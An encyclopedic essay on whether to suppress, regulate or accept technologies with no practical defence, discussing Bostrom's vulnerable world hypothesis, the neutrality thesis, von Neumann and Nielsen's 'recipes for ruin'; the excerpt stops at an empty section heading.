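# Technologies without a practical defence: whether to suppress, regulate or accept them

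## Bostrom's parable of a nuclear bomb that anyone could make

A technology has no practical defence if it makes mass harm possible and any protection against it would be too expensive, too unreliable or too late. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether any such technology exists or could exist, and about whether a society should suppress, regulate or accept one. Much of the recent argument starts from a thought experiment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make.

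The parable begins with real events. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech by Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, who had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, on which both reactors and bombs depend. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce, but Bostrom changes one fact of physics so that a bomb can be made with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass.

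Szilard first tries secrecy. He wants the few physicists most likely to have the same idea to stop publishing, but few will agree unless he explains why, and explaining would spread the knowledge he wants to contain. The real Szilard also urged colleagues not to publish and had some success, though several wanted to publish their work or considered openness a sacred value of science. In the parable, even complete success would only delay others from finding the method, because physics would keep advancing and before long any inventive science student could work it out.

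Szilard wins over Albert Einstein, and the two write to President Roosevelt, as they did in reality. The real letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. In the parable, Washington instead tries to ban nuclear physics everywhere outside a few guarded laboratories. It cannot tell the public why, because the explanation is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Suppose the ban survives Congress and the Supreme Court anyway. Universities close their physics departments, and the dismissed professors and doctoral students wonder what the secret could be. Some of them work it out. A few tell colleagues to impress them, and somebody who thinks the ban futile or wrong publishes the secret. Laboratory staff let things slip, spies carry the secret abroad, and foreign physicists discover it independently.

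None of these people has to be especially reckless. If *n* people know a secret and each has an independent probability *p* of publishing it, the chance that it stays secret is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. With 500 people and a 1 per cent chance that each publishes, the chance of secrecy is below 1 per cent. When the people share the same goals and differ only in judgement, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about publishing, however mistaken that person is. Bostrom calls this the unilateralist's curse.

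Once the secret is out, the authorities try to control the ingredients. Metal is too basic to civilization to eliminate. They can ban glassmaking and confiscate windowpanes, but shards will remain for a long time, and they can seize batteries, though some owners will have hidden theirs. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists, people with a grievance against some neighbouring state, and people who want to see what happens blow up cities. The survivors abandon the towns and give up electricity and glass. Police execute anyone they catch with forbidden materials, using paid informants, raids on homes and constant digital monitoring to find them. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, order collapses, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons, and the destruction stops only when nobody left has the skill to assemble a bomb from the rubble. Even then, the knowledge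 survives, or a later generation of physicists rediscovers it.

Apart from the recipe itself, much of this has a counterpart in history. The secret of the real bomb did not hold either. The Soviet Union tested its own four years after Hiroshima, and Bostrom reports that without its spies it would have needed only another year or two. The two superpowers' arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons today, no non-state group is believed ever to have had one, and nobody has used one in war since Nagasaki. Treaties and other efforts against proliferation deserve part of the credit, but inspectors had something to count only because a bomb needs a scarce material that takes a large industrial plant to make.

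An easily made nuclear bomb seemed plausible to people in 1945. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, an article for the weekly *Tribune* that October, Orwell recalled that while the weapon was still only a rumour, many people believed that once physicists had split the atom, "some lonely lunatic in a laboratory" might blow up civilization. He thought the most urgent question about the bomb was how hard it was to make, and he inferred from President Truman's remarks that only three or four countries could do so. Orwell held that expensive weapons favour despotism, while a simple weapon strengthens the weak "so long as there is no answer to it". He therefore thought that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have brought back barbarism, but might also have ended the centralised police state. In Bostrom's story, cheap bombs instead produce an extremely harsh police state. That seems more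 plausible for this weapon, because Orwell drew his rule from muskets and rifles, which win only when used by many people who want roughly the same thing, whereas one person with a bomb that can destroy a city needs nobody's agreement.

### The urn of inventions and the hypothesis

Bostrom generalises from the bomb by comparing human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial. Many others, including nuclear weapons, have been some shade of grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, which is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. (Europe's ocean-going ships and weapons did destroy civilizations in the Americas and Australia, but those civilizations had not invented them.) People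 cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, so Bostrom describes the present strategy as hoping that the urn holds no black ones.

Bostrom attributes the clean record to luck rather than careful policy. The record alone cannot show that he is right, since an urn with a few rare black balls would quite likely have produced the same history so far as an urn with none. But the easy-nukes story supports him, because Szilard's contemporaries could not have known in advance how difficult a bomb would be, and they went on with the research. If a bomb had turned out to be easy to make, nothing in their procedures would have stopped them.

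Bostrom himself points out limits to the image. If the colour of every ball is a complete surprise, a society can only choose how fast to draw. Real inventors often have some idea of what they might find, so he suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colour. He also ties some of them together with elastic, because one discovery can lead to others, and replaces the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors competing for gold, glory and citations. The textures matter for policy because differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that protection arrives first, makes sense only if people have some idea of what they will draw.

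The vulnerable world hypothesis, put loosely, is that the urn contains at least one black ball. The exact version is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for the present world order, and it has three features:

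- **Limited preventive policing.** States lack the real-time surveillance and interception that would make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to commit an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Murder is illegal everywhere and people still commit it.
- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate on the gravest shared problems, particularly where they see vital security interests at stake.
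- **Diverse motives.** The world contains a recognisably human range of aims. Many people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations have long used "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom's term also covers gaps in a state's control over its own inhabitants, and those gaps would let someone build and use the easy bomb.

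Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. With a little over eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion deaths. That share is more than double the share of humanity killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The economic threshold is also far outside experience, since world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

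Bostrom briefly mentions a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which the threshold is human extinction. He chose a lower threshold because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He presumes that even people who distrust government surveillance would accept far more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. The lower threshold makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, but it also makes the remedies harder to justify, because a remedy that risks lasting tyranny is easier to defend if it prevents extinction than if it prevents a disaster from which humanity would recover.

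Bostrom does not try to prove the hypothesis. He regards its truth as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. He took the same position when he restated the idea for general readers in Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*. The hypothesis would be difficult to refute because it sets no date, so no run of harmless inventions, however long, counts decisively against it. It also uses "technology" very broadly, to include scientific ideas, organisational techniques and even ideologies as well as machines.

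A vulnerability opens when someone discovers the dangerous method, and it closes when protection becomes reasonably affordable or people lose the ability to use the method. While it is open, a society can still survive if it changes the semi-anarchic condition enough to stop the method's use. The vulnerability never closes if nobody forgets the method and protection is impossible, as Bostrom thinks it may be against nuclear explosions.

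### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types by what causes the disaster. The easy bomb is his model for Type-1, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely under present conditions. The people responsible need not work together. One person who could make hydrogen bombs cheaply could hardly ruin civilization alone, because getting hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities without being caught would still be very hard. But if hundreds of people can each make a bomb, and each destroys one city for their own reasons, the total damage is the same as if they had conspired.

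The harder a weapon is to make, the more destructive it must be to threaten civilization. Bostrom shows this with two scenarios that require the same effort. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people must work for a year to produce one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. Such a world would be more dangerous than ours, especially if an organisation with money took an interest, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo might have done in 1995 or al-Qaeda in 2001. Most cities would probably still escape, and he judges that the case might not quite amount to a civilizational vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same work produces a biological agent that can kill billions in a single release. That would be a civilizational vulnerability, because one success anywhere would be enough, and Bostrom expects one within a few years.

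To cause 1.2 billion deaths, attackers who kill a million people at a time must succeed about 1,200 times. They need 12 successes if each attack kills a hundred million, and only one or two if each kills a billion or more. (The economic criterion would probably be met earlier, since the loss of a few hundred large cities might halve world output well before deaths reached 15 per cent.) A weapon that kills a million people at a time therefore has to be usable by a great many people before it threatens civilization, while one that kills a billion can be a threat even if it is fairly difficult to use. This is why Bostrom can call a technology a black ball even when no single use of it comes close to devastation.

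He argues that attackers would exist because a small fraction of people would choose any act, however self-defeating, so a large enough population would almost certainly include some of them. The parable assumes that these people would be numerous and competent enough to pose the threat it describes, which is a question of fact.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors with ordinary motives cause the destruction because technology has given them a reason to strike. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a reasonably secure ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because each believed that nobody could find and sink all of its missile submarines at once. Bostrom imagines that submarines had been easy to track, that one explosion could have wrecked fragile warheads over a wide area, and that missile launches had been very hard to detect.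 Whichever side fired first would then have come through relatively unharmed. Each government, knowing that the other could see this too, would have been under pressure to fire first. The real situation may have been closer to this scenario than people thought. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a time in the Cold War when the Americans could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were.

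In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each gain a little from an action that does slight damage. The damage adds up, so no powerful actor is needed. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming". Typical forecasts that assume no significant cut in emissions predict warming of 3 to 4.5 degrees Celsius by 2100. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, the same cars, farms and power stations might have produced a rise of 15 or 20 degrees, and no single driver or farmer would have had much reason to stop.

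Type-0 covers accidents, in which a technology carries a hidden risk and discovering it leads to devastation by default. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the bomb's designers, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 bore them out. Within weeks of that test, the philosopher Bertrand Russell publicly mentioned, in *The Atomic Bomb* (Russell, 1945), a fear among the bomb's makers that it might destroy the whole planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo test predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The explosion came to 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two isotopes of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Bostrom observes that it was fortunate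 that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the ones Oppenheimer ordered.

The burning atmosphere is an imperfect example of Type-0, because rivalry could have contributed to the disaster. If the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of igniting the air, the Manhattan Project's leaders might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. In a true Type-0 case, even perfectly coordinated actors would mistakenly choose to proceed. Bostrom's standard example is therefore "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form and destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed this possibility and judged it extremely unlikely, but an analysis can contain an unnoticed flaw, as the one for Castle Bravo did.

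The remedies that could work depend on the type of vulnerability. Perfect domestic policing would stop a lone bomber but not a government that stands to gain by striking first, and neither police nor treaties help against an experiment that everyone involved believes is safe. The problem of a weapon with no practical defence is worst in Type-1 vulnerabilities, because the users are numerous and hard to identify beforehand, and some do not mind dying.

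### Earlier warnings and the three responses

Bostrom's forerunners worried first about states and later about individuals and small groups. Churchill (1924), in *Shall we all commit suicide?*, wondered whether a bomb "no bigger than an orange" might one day destroy a township in a single blast, and he foresaw pilotless aircraft and deliberate pestilence. Freeman (2010), in *Churchill Asks the Perennial Question*, describes the essay as the first product of Churchill's friendship with the Oxford scientist Frederick Lindemann, and League of Nations officials distributed more than 250,000 copies of it in the United States within two weeks. Churchill had warring nations in mind and looked to the League for safety. Russell wanted an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs and control of all the world's uranium, though he feared that the idea was utopian. The mathematician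 John von Neumann gave his own warning in 1955. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. The Register (2000) reported that Joy ranked genetics, nanotechnology and robotics above the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction. A University of Washington course page reproduces his argument that small groups could misuse these technologies without large facilities or rare raw materials, and that "knowledge alone" would suffice. Four years later the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote a column on what he called insanely destructive devices. He pointed out that someone who builds an atomic bomb has built just one, whereas a malevolent virus could copy itself. In a class on the subject, Lessig and the investor Steve Jurvetson told students about engineered mousepox viruses that killed every unvaccinated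 mouse and 60 per cent of vaccinated ones, and asked how a society should protect itself. Foresight Institute's *Defending against replicating weapons* reports that the students first suggested government regulation and reduced freedoms.

Joy's answer was suppression, which means preventing a technology from being developed, published or possessed at all. He called it relinquishment. Churchill had gone some way towards this view in a later essay, "Fifty Years Hence", where he wrote that it would be much better to halt material progress than to be mastered by it. Bostrom rejects suppression as a general policy because he thinks ending all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but he supports it for a few dangerous lines of work. One of his examples is laser enrichment of uranium, which could make bomb material easier to produce and so bring the real world closer to the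 parable.

Regulation allows the technology but controls who gets it, what it is made from and how it is used. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy within months, arguing that the new technologies were inevitable and calling for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Bostrom's proposals for biology are more specific, including background checks for staff in some laboratories and a small number of closely monitored companies that would make DNA to order, in place of synthesis machines that anybody can buy. He thinks such measures would cover only some of the possible black balls. Where the ingredients are as common as glass and metal, control has to shift from materials to people, which leads him to universal surveillance and strong global governance.

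Acceptance means letting the technology spread and relying on deterrence, resilience, later defences or luck. In 1945 Orwell described one form of it, a tacit agreement among the great powers never to use the bomb on one another, which he thought the most likely outcome. Such deterrence works on governments because they have something to lose, but it does not work on the apocalyptic residual. Anyone who would accept an easy bomb must therefore expect either that very few people would use it or that a defence would arrive before they did.

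## Whether the danger lies in the design or in the misuse

In Bostrom's parable almost everyone owns glass, metal and a battery, and only a few people use them to blow up a city. On one view, the bombers are the whole problem and nothing is wrong with the bomb. Philosophers call the general form of this view the neutrality thesis, which holds that a tool is neither good nor bad and only its use can be either. A society that accepts the thesis will look for ways to deal with bad users, while one that rejects it has a reason to stop people from making some things at all. IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, observes that inventors also find comfort in the thesis, because it seems to absolve them of responsibility for what they create and to favour free and open innovation.

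### The neutrality thesis in its strongest form

Popular versions of the thesis that technology is neutral rely on examples. The American gun lobby's slogan is that people, not guns, kill people. Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull, and the mathematician Hannah Fry wrote that GPS began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps to deliver pizzas. Hardly anyone denies that many tools have both good and bad uses, but the philosophical thesis is stronger. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, states it as the claim that, necessarily, technological artefacts do not embody moral values, so a single possible artefact that did embody one would refute it.

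The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the thesis at length in 2014. He argued that if artefacts embodied values, people could identify those values by examining the artefacts, which they cannot do. When Pitt looks at a road bridge, he sees bricks, stones and pavement, and he asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. He defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, where the endorsement motivates action, and argues that a bridge cannot endorse anything. *All Technology is Value-neutral* defends a similar position, that only people hold values, but adds that technologies can advance or undermine those values and that not all technologies are beneficial.

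Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, considers a version of the thesis about effects, which holds that if a technology has bad effects, its users must have been reckless, negligent or malicious. Its defenders can even admit that some devices have no morally acceptable use, and add that only bad people would use or maintain them. Morrow rejects the thesis, but this version matters most for dangerous inventions because it is a claim about where harm comes from.

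### Functions, bridges and guns

Heyndels replies to Pitt that an artefact is more than a physical object because it has a function. A hammer can be a bad hammer, and a list of its weight and dimensions would not show that. Historians and sociologists find out what things are for by ordinary research, and sometimes they also learn what the makers valued. Spikes on a city bench, for example, are there to stop homeless people from sleeping on it. Functions can also change. By most accounts Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but people have used it for that.

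In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and if nothing else reasonably justifies those features. One of his examples, taken from the philosopher Eric Katz, is the furnaces of the Nazi death camps. They had extra chambers for speed and did not keep the ashes of different bodies apart, a design that made sense only for disposing of large numbers of murdered people.

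These replies succeed against Pitt, but the values a technology embodies are a poor guide to the dangers that concern Bostrom. A spiked bench embodies a nasty value but doesn't threaten civilization. The glass and batteries in the parable help to destroy a civilization, though they embody no such value.

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1986) examined how technical things embody power and authority. His best-known example is the low bridges over the Long Island parkways. Winner believed that the planner Robert Moses had built them low to keep out buses, and with them the Black New Yorkers who depended on buses to reach the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but Winner's argument about the atomic bomb does not depend on anyone's hidden motive. He called the bomb "an inherently political artifact" because he thought its lethal properties made a centralised,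 rigidly hierarchical chain of command the only way to control it.

"Demand" here has to mean what people must do to keep the bomb without disaster, since a careless government could leave one unguarded. In that sense, the claim is plausible for existing arsenals. But a chain of command can control a weapon only if an organisation holds it. If anyone can make a bomb at home, control has to extend to the whole population, which leads to the paid informants and raids on homes in Bostrom's parable.

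In *On Guns and other Devices*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg thinks guns are neutral only in the narrow sense that they can kill police as easily as robbers. In the wider society, he thinks they favour some ways of life over others. His example is feudal Japan, where aristocratic rule rested on skill with the sword, which upper-class men learned from childhood. A gun let an untrained person kill a samurai. The Tokugawa government collected the country's guns and put the gunmakers under its control. After Japan reopened in the nineteenth century, a citizen army with rifles defeated a samurai rebellion.

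He also says that a good rifle cost about $40 during the American Civil War, many months' pay for an unskilled labourer, whereas a far more powerful AK-47 sells for about $30 in African war zones. A weapon's consequences therefore depend partly on its price and on who else has one, and both can change a great deal while the basic idea of a gun stays the same.

The effect of carrying a gun also varies from person to person. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx and felt like a superhero when he carried a gun as a teenager. Canada knew that he would eventually pull the trigger if he kept carrying it. Both men may have described their experience accurately. A legislator deciding how many people should have guns needs to know how many of them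 would react as Canada did.

### Von Neumann's two claims

Von Neumann had advised the American armed forces since 1940, and a computer he created played a key part in building the hydrogen bomb. In *Can we survive technology?*, an article for *Fortune*, von Neumann (1955) argued that the crisis he saw coming arose from the growing scale on which people used technology, rather than from accidents or human error. The industrial revolution had made energy cheaper, control easier and communication faster. People still reacted and formed habits at their old pace, so they mostly used the extra speed to run larger operations in the same time. For nearly two centuries these operations could expand into new territory, which absorbed the tensions that technology created. By 1955 they had grown to nearly the size of the earth and had no more room to expand.

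Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), a blog post, reprints most of von Neumann's essay with notes on how its forecasts turned out. Von Neumann calls technology "neutral all through", meaning that it provides control for any purpose, but also writes that its danger "is intrinsic". These claims are compatible because he thinks the danger comes from power itself, which people can use for good or bad aims. He expected people to learn to control the climate, perhaps by spreading thin layers of coloured matter on ice to melt it, for about the cost of building a railway system. The knowledge needed to tame hurricanes would also make new forms of climatic warfare possible. He thought that the more useful such techniques were, the more they could destabilise the world.

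He therefore dismissed the prohibition of particular technologies as a "pseudosolution". The branches of science and technology are so intertwined that, in the long run, only an end to all technological progress would be enough. Governments had managed to keep military research separate from open research for perhaps five years at a time, but a ban would have to last. Harmful techniques have military value and are closely related to useful ones, so states would gain by cheating, and a ban would have to be enforced worldwide. But an authority able to do that could exist only in a world that had already settled its international problems. He also thought prohibition so contrary to the spirit of the industrial age that people would accept it only after the disasters they feared had happened. He would have preferred to abolish war, but he doubted that the revulsion left by the last war would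 endure. He concluded that the remaining option was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

Von Neumann thought scientists would soon be able to predict the detailed effects of intervening in the climate. Fabius Maximus points out that more than sixty years later they are still not close to doing so. Von Neumann also warned that most first guesses about the social effects of technology are wrong. His mistaken forecast about climate control is a reason to distrust any policy that depends on identifying dangerous inventions decades ahead.

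Von Neumann also overstated his case when he wrote that useful and harmful techniques can never be separated. *On Guns and other Devices* recounts how scientists found that a gas used in refrigerators was damaging the ozone layer. An international treaty obliged manufacturers to replace the gas, and people kept their refrigerators. This was possible because the damage was a by-product that nobody wanted. Martin (1996), in *Technological vulnerability*, notes that the companies had an interest in selling these chemicals but none in the ozone layer's sensitivity to them. A government that wants a weapon will not accept a harmless substitute, so von Neumann's argument is strongest where someone wants the harmful use.

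### Harm without malice

The refrigerants also pose a difficulty for the version of the neutrality thesis that blames bad effects on bad users. People bought refrigerators to keep food cold, and the early buyers could not have known about the damage to the ozone layer. Cars are similar. Martin observes that they rarely kill more than a few people at once but kill many tens of thousands every year, although manufacturers have invested in reducing accidents. Bostrom's scenario of worse global warming is another example. The physicists who miscalculated the Castle Bravo explosion were experts trying to get the answer right.

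A defender of the thesis can reply, often correctly, that a careless driver caused each crash or that a chemist should have tested the gas. But if unavoidable ignorance and ordinary self-interest also count as failings, every harm has a guilty user by definition, and the thesis is no longer a finding about technology.

A better account is that a technology is dangerous by design if its likely range of users and uses, including mistakes, leads to catastrophe whatever any one user intends. "Design" here means properties such as power, price and ease of use, so a technology can be dangerous by design even if its designer meant well.

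Suppose that *N* people have the device and that each has an independent probability *p* of causing a disaster with it in a given year, whether deliberately or by mistake. The chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With a million owners and a one-in-a-million chance for each, it is about 63 per cent, even though each owner is very unlikely to cause one. If the device were a rifle, the same figures would mean about one shooting a year, which would be terrible for the victim but would not threaten civilization. The design determines how much harm a single use can do. It also affects *N*, because more people can obtain something cheap and simple. It affects *p* too, because some devices are easy to set off by accident, but *p* also depends on the people who have the device.

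This definition is compatible with much of the neutrality thesis. It attributes no aims to objects, which is consistent with Pitt's claim that only people have values. It also makes a technology's danger depend on the population that has it. Nuclear bombs are less dangerous held by nine governments than they would be in every household, and a society of reliably careful and peaceful people could own them safely. Better policing or a change in human motives could therefore, in principle, remove the danger without changing the device. People also remain responsible for what happens, and Heyndels counts the makers among those responsible.

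Under this definition, blaming the user does not justify leaving the device unrestricted. If nobody can identify the one dangerous owner in a million beforehand, the authorities can only punish him after he has destroyed a city.

Miller objects that expected misuse is a weaker reason not to build something than evil embodied in the thing itself. Engineers who rely on expected misuse have to weigh it against the good uses, and people can think of some benefit in almost anything, even slavery. This hardly matters for Bostrom's black balls, because few benefits could outweigh 1.2 billion deaths. Weighing is difficult when the benefits are large and the catastrophe is improbable or far off, as with von Neumann's climate control, but calling such a technology evil would not make the decision easier.

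### Four ways to have no practical defence

Whether misuse ends in catastrophe also depends on what protection people have. In the extreme case, protection is physically impossible. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen gives the example of a cheap and easy recipe for creating a large black hole on the surface of the earth. He considers such a recipe logically possible but implausible, and says he does not lie awake worrying about it.

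A defence can also be possible but require too much sacrifice or money. The survivors in Bostrom's parable protect themselves from further bombs by abandoning their towns and giving up electricity, and so lose much of what they wanted to protect. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that, as Martin notes, could disrupt microcircuits across a continent. Engineers know how to shield equipment against it, but shielding every circuit in a civilian economy would be enormously expensive.

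Some defences would work but would come too late. Von Neumann feared that even a minor invention in nuclear weaponry could decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure. He contrasted this with the First World War, when people said that the British fleet's commander could lose the empire in an afternoon, but navies were fairly safe from technological surprise. A countermeasure that comes too late for one war may still be useful in a later one, if the losing side survives to build it.

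Finally, a defence may exist but not be reliable enough. In the mousepox experiments that Lessig and Jurvetson described to their students, most of the vaccinated mice still died. If a defence stops each attack with a probability of 99.9 per cent, the chance that it stops all of 1,200 attacks is only about 30 per cent. Whether that is reliable enough depends on the weapon. Civilization would survive one or two failures against a weapon that kills a million people at a time, but perhaps not against one that kills a billion.

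Some of these obstacles are more permanent than others. Shielding may get cheaper, a laboratory can start work on a countermeasure before anyone needs it, and a vaccine can improve. Only physical impossibility cannot be overcome with money and research, and people can mistake one of the other obstacles for it.

### Recipes for ruin and the magnesium planet

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) uses "recipe for ruin" to mean a simple, easily executed and nearly ungovernable procedure that could end humanity or do catastrophic damage to the world. In a later essay, Nielsen specifies that the recipe must be cheap and that an individual or small group with typical education and resources must be able to follow it. Nobody knows of such a recipe today.

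He at first assumed that the existence of these recipes depended only on the laws of physics and a civilization's level of technology. He now thinks it also depends on accidents of history and surroundings. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune. The order of invention also matters. If engineers had built an effective missile shield before several countries deployed large numbers of intercontinental missiles, those missiles would have posed a much smaller threat.

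Even the difficulty of making a nuclear bomb is a less reliable safeguard than it looks. Nielsen calculates that the energy in one kiloton of explosive yield would cost only about $50,000 as electricity. The difficulty therefore comes from the scarce material rather than the cost of energy.

To show how a civilization could be vulnerable without suspecting it, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and widespread magnesium sand, each grain covered by a thin, inert coating of magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. Then somebody produces a little oxygen and an intense spark, and the magnesium ignites through its coating. It burns so hot that it breaks down the surrounding carbon dioxide, releasing more oxygen that feeds the fire. The fire spreads from grain to grain and destroys everything in its path. A warning about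 fire would have sounded absurd to the inhabitants until they understood the chemistry, and by then anyone could start one.

The example of the planet also shows that the danger depends on the surroundings as well as on the device and its user. A spark-maker that is a convenience on Earth could destroy that world, even if the user were merely curious. The sand alone would not determine the outcome, because chemists who learned of the danger early enough might clear firebreaks before anyone struck a spark.

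The fact that a disaster has never happened by chance gives some reassurance about natural accidents, but much less about deliberate design. People have argued that a form of matter that would convert all the water it touched must be impossible, because otherwise it would already have arisen by chance. Nielsen answers that water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random events have tried only a tiny fraction of them. A person who understands water does not search at random, and so might find an arrangement that chance has missed.

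Some recipes for ruin might be extremely difficult to defend against whatever the environment and whatever other technologies exist. Nielsen calls these "dominant". The black hole would be one. He worries more about "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves and spread destructively, if it turned out to be easy to create. He argues that something similar has happened at least twice, when life began and when oxygen first filled the atmosphere. These precedents show that self-copying things can transform a planet, but not that a small group could make it happen quickly, since the rise of oxygen took many millions of years.

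Nielsen believes that people will probably discover recipes for ruin if science continues under its present institutions, and that artificial superintelligence would speed this up. He states this as an opinion, without arguing for it in detail. He suspects that physicists and chemists find it more convincing than economists do because their training gives them a stronger sense of how much potential lies hidden in matter. That may explain the disagreement, but it does not show which side is right. If a dominant recipe does exist, he thinks the only protection will probably be to suppress the branches of science and technology that lead to it.

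## The case for suppression

If a dominant recipe for ruin exists and people learn it, any response other than suppression has to keep working against everyone who knows it. No defence stops the weapon, and deterrence does not work on someone who is willing to die. Police would have to stop every attempt beforehand, in every country, for as long as anyone remembered the method. A society avoids these problems if it never discovers the recipe.

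There are also fewer people to restrain before the discovery than after it. If a million people owned the technology and each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster in a given year, a disaster that year would be more likely than not. With 50 researchers who each had the same chance, the risk would be about 1 in 20,000 a year. Researchers handling something new may well be more prone to accidents than later owners, but each would have to be about 20,000 times more dangerous for the total risk to be as high.

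The loss from abstaining may be small in comparison. Devastation in Bostrom's sense can mean 1.2 billion deaths, so a one-in-ten-thousand chance of it amounts to 120,000 expected deaths. Research that carried such a risk would be worth doing only if it saved at least that many lives that nothing safer could save. The weak point of this argument is the probability, because anyone can assign a one-in-ten-thousand chance to an imagined catastrophe, and the same calculation would then justify banning almost any research. A case for suppression therefore needs evidence about a particular danger.

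Joy wanted people to limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and hoped scientists would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath. Nielsen would close only the branches that lead to a dominant recipe. He once considered taking his own book about neural networks offline, but decided that such gestures were short-sighted. Relinquishment has to be collective, because one scientist who abstains achieves little if others continue the work.

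### Permanent stagnation and the completion conjecture

Bostrom objects that general relinquishment would require almost ending invention worldwide. He defines technology broadly, so closing a few laboratories would not be enough. He thinks a complete halt is unrealistic, and he would count the resulting "permanent stagnation" as itself an existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose most of what it might have become. A halt would also leave people with existing nuclear weapons and no new defences against them.

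Another objection is that suppression cannot last. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg discusses Bostrom's 2009 technology completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. For example, Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew, and helicopters arrived a few centuries later. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991.

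The conjecture that people will build everything possible is about capabilities, such as flying or killing a city's population, which people can often reach by several routes. It is false if applied to every individual machine, because the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while time and materials are finite. Even some fairly simple machines will never exist. The conjecture also implies that the historical accidents that lead inventors down a particular path matter only for a while. Sandberg sees this as a reason for people to coordinate and try to make the conjecture false.

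The stagnation objection does not apply to a narrow ban, because people can give up one line of research and continue with the rest. Bostrom would discourage work on biological weapons and on any climate engineering that would let a single person drastically alter the climate. He thinks the slightly cheaper nuclear energy from laser enrichment of uranium could hardly make up for the added danger, and he would prefer enrichment to become harder than it is now.

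The completion conjecture is only a partial objection to narrow bans. If it is true, a ban on something important will eventually fail, but it doesn't specify when. A ban with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years, during which people might develop a defence or better institutions. The conjecture also gives less reason to expect a particular dangerous device to be built if people can get what they want from it in another way. Sandberg is pessimistic about banning deadly technologies that someone could develop cheaply and secretly, because any large population contains outliers who will ignore a ban. He thinks bans work better on research than on finished technologies, since most researchers work openly, try to obey the law and depend on other people for money and prestige.

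### A map of possible technologies

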